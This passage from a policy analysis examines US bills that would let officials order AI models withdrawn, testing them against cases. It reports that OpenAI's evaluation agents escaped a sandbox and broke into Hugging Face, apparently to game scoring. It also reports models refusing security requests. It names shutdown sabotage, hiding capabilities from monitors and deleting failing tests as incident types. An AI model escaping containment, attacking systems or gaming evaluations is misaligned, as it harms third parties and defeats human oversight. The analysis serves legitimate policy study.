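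The frameworks strongly support the argument that competition weakens developers' promises, since OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. Competition has weakened the companies' conduct less than their written promises. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 while competing intensely for business customers, and there is no public evidence that a developer knowingly released a model below its own standard because a competitor was about to overtake it.

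No developer has yet publicly withdrawn its leading model over a dangerous capability without a government order. Yet part of the case for releasing powerful hosted models is that the developer can withdraw them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, considers misuse of such models relatively low-stakes because it expects someone to notice small-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model before anything larger happens. This reasoning depends on the developer being willing to withdraw the model, and most of the promises leave open whether it would.

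Voluntary action also fails when the developer and the government disagree about whether there is a problem. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 jailbreak minor, so even its 2024 promise to de-deploy a dangerous model would probably not have led it to act. A promise can make a company act on its own judgement, but officials who disagree with it still need legal power or some other pressure.

A law could at least protect a careful company from losing customers to a less careful one. The September accord cannot, because, as the Cato Institute points out, it does not bind a new developer that never signed it. Anthropic wrote in June that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally", and the accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Codifying the accord as it stands would require every developer to have controls, auditors and a board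 committee, but each company would still decide when to withdraw a model.

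## Bills that would create an express power

Several bills would let a government, rather than the developer, decide to withdraw a model. The first prominent one would have granted only part of that power. Under the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a 2024 bill usually called SB 1047, a developer would have needed two things before training a large model: the ability to shut it down completely and a written protocol stating when it would do so. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that had released its weights would not have had to shut down downloaded copies. No official could have ordered a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction against a company that broke the law.

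The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, left the shutdown duty out of SB 53, which California passed a year later. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026, and other members there have already revived the idea.

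### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. CISA would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

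The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Non-commercial use is exempt. The bill probably would not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, but it might cover a cloud company that earned enough from running those weights.

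Under the revenue test as drafted, a developer could argue that every new model is exempt in the year of its launch, which is when outsiders are most likely to find new weaknesses. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means that particular model, the bill would not have applied to it until January 2027 at the earliest. A court might instead read the phrase as covering all Claude models, and CISA could change the definition by rule.

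A covered company would need to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

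The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four things had happened:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
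- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last item requires no minimum harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so deleting a test would hardly justify a shutdown, but it could justify some kind of order.

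An op-ed republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), describes a bill for "an imminent or catastrophic-risk event", but the bill's text requires the Secretary to find that an incident "has occurred". Officials who expected an imminent disaster could not use the power to prevent it unless the system had already done something on the list.

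The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

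Penalties, imposed after notice and a hearing, could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. By comparison, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision. An order has no expiry date and need not specify what the company must do to end it. Congress would get a report on each order, but the public might not. A company that received an order could be left waiting for officials to change their minds, much as Anthropic was in June.

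### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

On 21 July, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the test as an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation".

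OpenAI ran the evaluation in a sandbox, an isolated environment with just enough internet access for the models to download software tools. According to the op-ed on Lieu's website, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and were loose on the internet for four days. They used exposed logins to enter at least four public services before reaching Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the breach in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to work out how the evaluation was scored.

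The bill might not cover this episode, because it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during a structured test. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. The exclusion is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown order, and that purpose does not cover breaking into another company.

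The department's reading is more sensible, but OpenAI's is simpler, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled. The three Anthropic incidents disclosed that summer raise the same problem. The models in those cases did not need to escape, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left an internet connection open.

Even if the department won that argument, it would still have to show that the bill applied to the models. OpenAI had not offered the unreleased model to anyone and had earned nothing from GPT-5.6 in 2025. As drafted, the bill probably would not have covered the breach.

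CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that the exclusion leaves out the events that prompted the bill. This is a real defect, but the sponsors probably did not write the exclusion with the attack in mind, because their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. They did, however, leave the exclusion in. They could largely fix the defect by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and by covering models that a company uses internally.

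An order might not have helped much anyway, because the attack ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The bill would then have given the company 15 days to report. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten this to seven days, which is still longer than the agents were loose, and would send the reports to the Commerce Department.

### Would it have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak?

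The Fable 5 case is easier because all but the first of the four kinds of incident concern a system acting against its developer's wishes, while Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to follow a user's instructions. The model wrote exploit code that Anthropic did not want it to write, but nobody died, nobody reported large losses, and the model hid nothing. Officials might say that the model had altered its own safety restrictions, which the bill gives as an example of lost control. But it was the researchers who got past the restrictions, while testing the model.

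The bill would require a company to be able to suspend any "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of illegal activity. This tool would have suited the case better, because a use pattern could include the prompts Amazon used. It is unclear whether the Secretary could compel a suspension without first finding that an incident had occurred.

PYMNTS reports that Lieu and Moran cited the June order as a reason for their bill. The bill would not have authorised that order. It also would not have prevented it, because nothing in the text stops the Commerce Department from using export controls.

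### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains a much more detailed emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Most of it deals with safety frameworks, audits and incident reports for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

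This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving help with a biological, cyber or similar weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The Secretary can issue an order before the harm happens, and the order can cover a developer's internal use of a model, so Commerce could have stopped OpenAI's evaluation if it had foreseen damage on that scale.

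The procedure has two stages. In the first, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. He can skip the notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it, but must explain why in writing. The order must describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", any repair that would remove it, and the criteria for lifting the restrictions. It lapses after 45 days at most.

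The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. He must hand over the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. He can then issue a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. He can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. He must lift any order once the developer has met its criteria or the danger has passed. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to 10 years in prison.

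These rules would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June. Lutnick would have had to state what was wrong and how to fix it, and he could have limited his order to the version of Fable 5 without the new classifier. But an 18-day shutdown would still have ended before any court reviewed its merits, because the bill bars lawsuits against provisional orders except on constitutional grounds. The hearing would not help much either, because the Secretary could appoint the official who conducts it and would have up to 40 days from the order to decide. Congress could amend the bill to let a judge suspend a provisional order that plainly lacked evidence, without delaying justified ones.

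It is also unclear how the bill would treat Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could write the same exploit code. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model, so information available only from another chatbot would not be excluded. But another part of the definition covers only help that is "not publicly available", and an answer that anyone can get from a cheap rival model is arguably publicly available. Congress should settle this before the next dispute, because developers will nearly always compare their model with others.

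Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over action taken outside it, and courts could not enforce that action. This might even cover a phone call like Lutnick's to Altman, since the clause applies to "any action" meant to limit a release. But officials could avoid the clause by giving another reason, unless a court found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real grounds. Lutnick, for example, could again cite the diversion of models to foreign military intelligence, as he did in his letter to Anthropic.

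### The Senate draft and the proposed ban

Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block the release of models that the government judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that named John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as negotiators. The proposal would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and had not published any text. A power to block a release would not necessarily let officials withdraw a model already in use.

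*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. According to their summary, the bill would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system capable of disempowering humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules.

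Advanced models would need the department's approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or "rendered inoperative". People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

The sponsors list unauthorised cyberattacks among the capabilities that the department would make developers remove, so the bill would very likely have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face. It might also have applied to the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether or not anyone had found a jailbreak. Much depends on how officials interpret the definition. The best models arguably already match human performance on a broad range of tasks, although Tom's Guide expects existing chatbots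 to remain available.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | A model the government judges unsafe | Superintelligence or dangerous capabilities |
| Standard of proof | None stated | Preliminary determination, then a written finding backed by adequate evidence | Not settled | Not in the sponsors' summary |
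| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Not settled | New AI department |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable terms of 90 days | Not reported | Permanent ban; pause lasts until rules exist |
| Appeal | Reconsideration by the Secretary; appeals court | Hearing; courts mostly after a final order | Federal court | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| State law | No general override | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Not in the sponsors' summary |

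The FRONTIER Act would limit the states less than the table may suggest. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as its targets. The bill does not include shutdown capabilities among the subjects it would bar states from regulating, so California could perhaps still impose a duty like the one in SB 1047.

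### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful standard for these bills because its regulators have long experience of stopping a product before they fully understand what is wrong with it. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The US Federal Aviation Administration at first let the aircraft keep flying, but grounded them on 13 March after wreckage and improved satellite data showed similarities between the two flights.

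The agency published its order that day, citing this evidence and acknowledging that investigators still had to establish whether the crashes had a common cause. The order had no end date, but in August 2020 the agency published a list of repairs it proposed to require before the aircraft could return to service, and invited comments for 45 days. That November it lifted the order for aircraft with new flight-control software, rerouted wiring and tested sensors, and it required new training for pilots.

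Lutnick's June order compares badly with this. He also acted on incomplete evidence, which is defensible in an emergency, but he published neither the evidence nor the conditions for return. The Kill Switch Act would require an incident first, roughly as the aviation agency waited for a crash, yet it would not require published reasons or return conditions. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, though it would not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders. If he rescinded one after 18 days, he would have to publish his reasons for lifting it, but not the order. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

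The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX against detailed technical rules, so it could measure the repairs against them. No such rules exist for a language model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this gap by requiring a technical assessment before a final order if the department has published relevant test methods, but it does not require the department to publish any.

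Vehicle recalls require more evidence and take longer. A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the road safety regulator within five working days and repair the cars for free. To force a recall, the regulator must investigate, publish an initial decision and hear the company's case, and the company can then challenge the order in court. Owners can usually keep driving in the meantime, but dealers may not sell a new car with the defect until it is fixed. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from signing up new customers while existing ones kept their access, as happened with DeepSeek's app in South Korea. This would suit a flaw that harms users gradually, but it would do little against a jailbreak, because attackers may already have accounts.

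### Could attackers use the switch?

The main technical objection to a compulsory shutdown mechanism is that an attacker might take control of it. CyberScoop's commentary calls the mechanism a "backdoor", a weakness built in deliberately. As banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker could use it to disrupt all of them at once. The commentary adds that foreign governments will hesitate to rely on American agents that Washington can order shut down.

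Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. A researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it the following year. CyberScoop says the flaw let unauthorised people exploit the backdoor, but Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while locking the government out. This points to a different risk, that a mandatory mechanism may fail against the people, or AI systems, it is meant to control. The Kill Switch Act at least provides for this risk by treating interference with a shutdown as an incident.

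The comparison is also limited because the Clipper Chip depended on keys that the government held, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the company keeps the controls and the government can only order it to use them. Most developers of hosted models already have such controls. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June, though no law required it to maintain a switch, and an attacker with enough access to its systems could presumably have done the same.

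A legal mandate could still increase the danger. To satisfy inspectors, a company might replace several separate controls with a single control that stops everything quickly, which would be a more valuable target. The risk depends largely on CISA's rules, which could require two people to approve a shutdown, controls on a network the model cannot reach, and a backup for essential customers. The bill directs CISA to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but it does not mention protecting the shutdown mechanism itself, which is surprising given that a cybersecurity agency would administer the law.

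Supporters have mostly responded with general arguments for keeping AI under human control. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that "slips out of human control". A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. That partly answers the worry about sales, since a hospital or power company would want to know that someone can stop a malfunctioning agent, but a foreign ministry may be less reassured if the US government can order the shutdown.

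The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its operators. An ordinary software switch might fail in that case, but that is more a reason to add a physical means of cutting power or network connections, and to test it regularly, than to have no switch.

### Prospects after the November elections

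None of these bills had passed either chamber by early December 2026. Any that have not become law when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. PolicyRisk lists at least 10 members who had joined the two original sponsors by early October, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. His chances of passing it should improve in January, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

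In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to this and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu also opposes federal rules that would block stricter state laws, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. The original version of the Act offered developers one national standard in return for federal oversight, and without that exchange Republican votes may be harder to find.

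The Sanders and Casar bill remains in committee. The Senate negotiators still have not published any text, and Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda when the Democrats take over. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

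Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any new power to withdraw a model will therefore need the votes of at least four Republican senators, and either President Trump's consent or enough additional Republican votes to override his veto.

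## The case for and against, tested on the cases

These are the main cases in which people lost access to a model, or had to wait for one, after a government stepped in.

| Case | Who acted, and how | Notice | Evidence disclosed | Who lost access | How long | Condition for return | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy regulator; order | None | Published grounds | Users in Italy | Four weeks | Seven published requirements | Possible, but OpenAI negotiated instead |
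| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Privacy regulator; order | Two days of questions | Published in outline | Users in Italy | Indefinite | None agreed | Possible; no case reported |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy regulator; recommendation, binding once accepted | About two weeks of questions | Findings published later | New users of the app | Ten weeks | Better handling of users' data | None |
| Gemma, US, 2025 | One senator; request | A week to reply | Examples in a public letter | Users of one Google website | Indefinite | None specific | None |
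| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Regulators; blocks | Warnings in Malaysia | The images were public | Users in each country | Up to three weeks | Promises from X | None before the blocks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Commerce Department; order | 90 minutes by phone, according to a company source | Spoken only | Everyone | 18 days | New classifier and commitments | A customer sued, then dropped the case |
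| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | White House; request | Talks before launch | None published | Everyone except about 20 companies | 13 days | Government testing | None |

Most of these governments got much of what they wanted within weeks, and no court ruled on a restriction while it lasted. Officials gave their reasons publicly when the complaint was about privacy, false statements or images, but withheld the evidence when it was about hacking. The restrictions also tended to go further than the complaints. Italians lost a chatbot over privacy notices and age checks, Indonesians lost Grok's text answers over its images, and Americans lost Fable 5 under an order about foreigners. South Korea's pause on new downloads was narrower. Publishing the conditions did not obviously restore access sooner, since ChatGPT was unavailable for longer than Fable 5, but the cases are too few and too different to prove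 much about timing.

### Where the parties stand

Few of the people arguing over Fable 5 wanted the government to have no power over model releases. Amodei had asked for such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, two days before the order. He bases his proposal on the US aviation regulator. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that the assessment showed to be unacceptably risky, and releases that fell short would be "blocked or reversed". Amodei wants the power limited to those four risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

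His proposal is vague about the kind of problem that arose two days later. Fable 5 had gone through thousands of hours of testing, but Amazon found the bypass after launch. Amodei does not say how quickly an assessor would have to judge such a finding, or whether officials could suspend the model in the meantime. Fable 5 would probably have stayed online in June if officials lacked that power. If they had it, his scheme would need a standard for using it, which the essay does not offer.

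Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, took a similar position after the order. MacKenzie, in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who wants the government to be able to block models "in extraordinary situations" but thought this decision did not meet the standard of a clear, rules-based process. Amodei thanks Carson for comments on his essay, so the resemblance is not surprising.

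Sacks defended the order as a temporary response to one company's refusal, and wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. He did not ask for a standing power. Japan Today reports that several Trump supporters who had opposed AI regulation until a few weeks earlier, including the investor Marc Andreessen, also defended the order. Dean Ball and others accused them of intellectual dishonesty.

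Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, imagines an America without a drug regulator, where a company makes a drug that cures a cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. After some patients end up in hospital, a government that had boasted of not licensing drugs bans it indefinitely. Ball thinks officials may have wanted an apology as much as a remedy. The analogy favors the government by including injured patients, since nobody has reported a victim of the Fable 5 bypass. But it also understates the government's case, because a cyberattack harms people who never used the model, while a drug's side effects harm the patients who take it.

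*Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Ball took a job at OpenAI that same week. He therefore had little commercial reason to defend Anthropic, though OpenAI has its own reasons to dislike unpredictable licensing.

### Why the developer should not decide alone

The developer and its customers get most of the benefit of keeping a model online, while much of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to encrypt a hospital's records, the hospital suffers even though it never agreed to Anthropic's terms of use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is scathing about the June order but accepts this argument for oversight, saying that private companies should not decide "what risks society should bear".

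Officials don't bear all the consequences of their decisions either, since a needless withdrawal harms the model's users and developer. Victims could instead sue the developer afterwards, but they would have to trace the attack to a particular model, and a lawsuit can't undo a leak of medical records. Grok is the best case for intervening to protect outsiders. The women in the altered photographs had no contract with xAI to enforce, and X's first response was to keep the tool available to paying users. The Fable 5 case supports the argument less, because officials feared harm to outsiders but nobody reported any.

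A developer also loses money by withdrawing a model. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both hoped to go public as soon as this year, which made it a bad time to lose a flagship product.

Anthropic has made real commercial sacrifices for safety, but they are weak evidence that it would take down a model that was already earning money. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it says "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic made these sacrifices in order to launch the model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence too, because it had not yet released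 that model.

### Secret information and speed

Governments sometimes know things about a threat that a company does not. Tom's Hardware reports that officials worried the cyber capabilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be available "to people who shouldn't have them", and that a Chinese group had reportedly gained access to a model. According to Transformer, one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus "is hardened", perhaps within a few weeks.

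That would be a serious reason, and Anthropic could not have worked it out itself, because the government knows best which of its own systems are exposed. But it doesn't fit well with Sacks's account. If the official was right, patching the jailbreak would not have been enough, because Anthropic could not harden federal networks. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, and nobody has said publicly whether the hardening was finished by then.

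Secrecy can also hide a mistake, and a developer can't fix a problem that officials won't describe. Anthropic says that officials did not mention the suspected Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If officials had evidence of that access, sharing it would have let the company check its list of partners, a better response to that threat than a new classifier. They could have briefed a few employees with security clearance. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this problem by requiring the Commerce Secretary to hand over the information behind a provisional order at a hearing.

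The need to act quickly is easier to defend, because someone who learns a working jailbreak can use it the same day, and a judge can't decide a technical dispute that fast. According to Japan Today, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied that a functioning administration would have asked Anthropic for more testing or safeguards before the release. This is good advice in general, but a government may still have to act after release. Amazon found its bypass within two days of the launch, after all the earlier testing had missed it. More tests might have missed it too, so a government that relies only on checks before release will sometimes be too late.

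Officials who act in an emergency should still give their reasons soon afterwards. Italy stopped ChatGPT without warning, but it published its grounds at once and its conditions for lifting the order within two weeks. A fast order also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI did not when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether officials can judge the evidence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the reported jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers make requests like that every day, so if the description is fair, officials mistook a normal use of the product for an attack. Anthropic added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

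AI Village, a group of security researchers that tests AI systems, has less at stake and has made a similar argument. It has run events at the hacker conference DEF CON to expose weaknesses in models' guardrails, including one in which the Defense Department took part. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* agrees with Lutnick that determined attackers can get past such guardrails, but calls this a fundamental limitation of language models. It argues that a rule demanding perfect resistance would be "impossible to apply consistently across frontier models".

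In the end the government accepted less than perfection. Officials could also have been right about the underlying danger even if they were wrong about Amazon's finding. CEPA, a think tank, argues that Washington habitually overestimates its technological lead and that at least four other countries have hacking capabilities at or near the American level. The same commentary cites estimates that Mythos can do in hours what takes other tools weeks. That speed may add little for a rival state that already has skilled hackers, but it could matter a great deal to a criminal gang with only a few.

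The GPT-5.6 preview more strongly supports the worry about officials' judgement, because the restrictions covered even the cheaper versions and the government published no assessment explaining why.

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, shared the administration's worry about Fable 5. According to the law firm Steptoe, he said on television that the models' reach into federal and financial systems was "very concerning" and agreed with the government. He was also one of the five senators who called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter of 3 August. He could consistently believe that the danger was real and that the procedure was bad.

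### What defenders lost

On 14 June, security professionals sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, an open letter asking them to lift the controls. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter, and AI Village helped to draft it. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two days later, the letter had nearly 150 signatories.

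The signatories argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without enough risk to justify it, and that other leading models had the weakness Amazon had found. These claims are in some tension. If other models were just as good at finding flaws, defenders could switch to one and lose little. If Fable 5 was much better, an attacker who got past its safeguards stood to gain much more. Both claims can be true if Amazon's finding was ordinary and the model as a whole was exceptional, but then the danger depends on how much more the technique could get the model to do.

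The effect also differed between groups of defenders. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked much security work, so specialists lost more from the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which only selected partners could access. Fable 5 mattered more to ordinary programmers who repair their own code. AI Village points out that attackers now exploit flaws sooner after someone reports them, and that many independent and open-source developers use AI coding agents to keep up. Many of these developers are not US citizens, so the order would have excluded them even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

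Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". He assumed that adversaries already had models almost as powerful. That may be true of some governments, but an attacker who depended on Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June like everyone else.

Lutnick more or less conceded the defenders' point when he let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before he lifted the order. A government could avoid much of this harm by exempting such organisations from the start. The July break-in at Hugging Face also supports the defenders' point, although it involved no withdrawal. According to the five senators, the company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests. Defenders who can't use one model will turn to the next best, which may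 be foreign.

### Retaliation and favouritism

A government that can order a model withdrawn can use that power to punish the developer. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic "clear retaliation" for the company's refusal to lift its limits on military use, and treats the June export controls as a continuation of the same campaign. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had anything to do with the order. Reece (2026), a blogger who quotes Sacks's post, answers that "surely the mistrust between everyone does influence these decisions".

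The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that the danger of retaliation is real. A federal judge found the measures retaliatory, although an appeals court has since disagreed about one of them. The GPT-5.6 case weakens the charge that the June order was retaliatory, since officials also restricted a company they were not fighting. A statute could reduce the risk by limiting the grounds for an order and making officials put their evidence in writing. But an official who dislikes a company could still examine its models more closely than anyone else's, and with enough effort would probably find a jailbreak.

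Critics of Amodei worry about the opposite kind of favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse him of using strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation, comparing his plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Amodei could answer that the tests he proposes apply only above a threshold of computing power, so small developers would be exempt.

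That answer doesn't work for a large developer that publishes its weights. A regulator can allow a hosted model despite doubts about its safety and order it withdrawn later, but it would have to be nearly certain that an open-weight model was safe before its release. Anthropic would gain from this difference in treatment, but the difference in risk is real, and the rule would be defensible whoever proposed it.

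Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that the company had invited heavy controls, but saw the order as a significant step towards politicised, centralised control of computing. Anthropic's warnings may explain why officials were nervous, but they don't show whether Amazon's bypass was dangerous.

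### Whether people will still report flaws

Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic, which is what a developer wants researchers to do. Within days, that finding had helped take the product offline. Another developer might respond by making outside testers sign stricter confidentiality terms or by not recording what they find. A researcher who relies on a model for her work might keep quiet about a flaw. Developers could also build less capable security tools. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Stamos as saying that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

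Anthropic's conduct since then does not support these fears. The company promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and it started a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. But it took both steps while the government could still reimpose the controls, and they don't show how independent researchers or other companies will behave.

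A legal duty to report takes some of the choice away from developers. The EU already imposes one for serious incidents, but its officials still learned of some from the press. A duty also wouldn't help with flaws the developer never hears of, so a government that wants outsiders to keep reporting has to avoid making them regret it. It could, for example, give the developer a fixed period for repairs after a report and require immediate withdrawal only for the most severe findings.

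The government itself may be disclosing less. In a letter dated 26 June, a senator asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its tests of frontier models (U.S. Senate, 2026). If the reports are right, outsiders have lost one of the few independent checks on what either side claims about a model.

### Foreign customers

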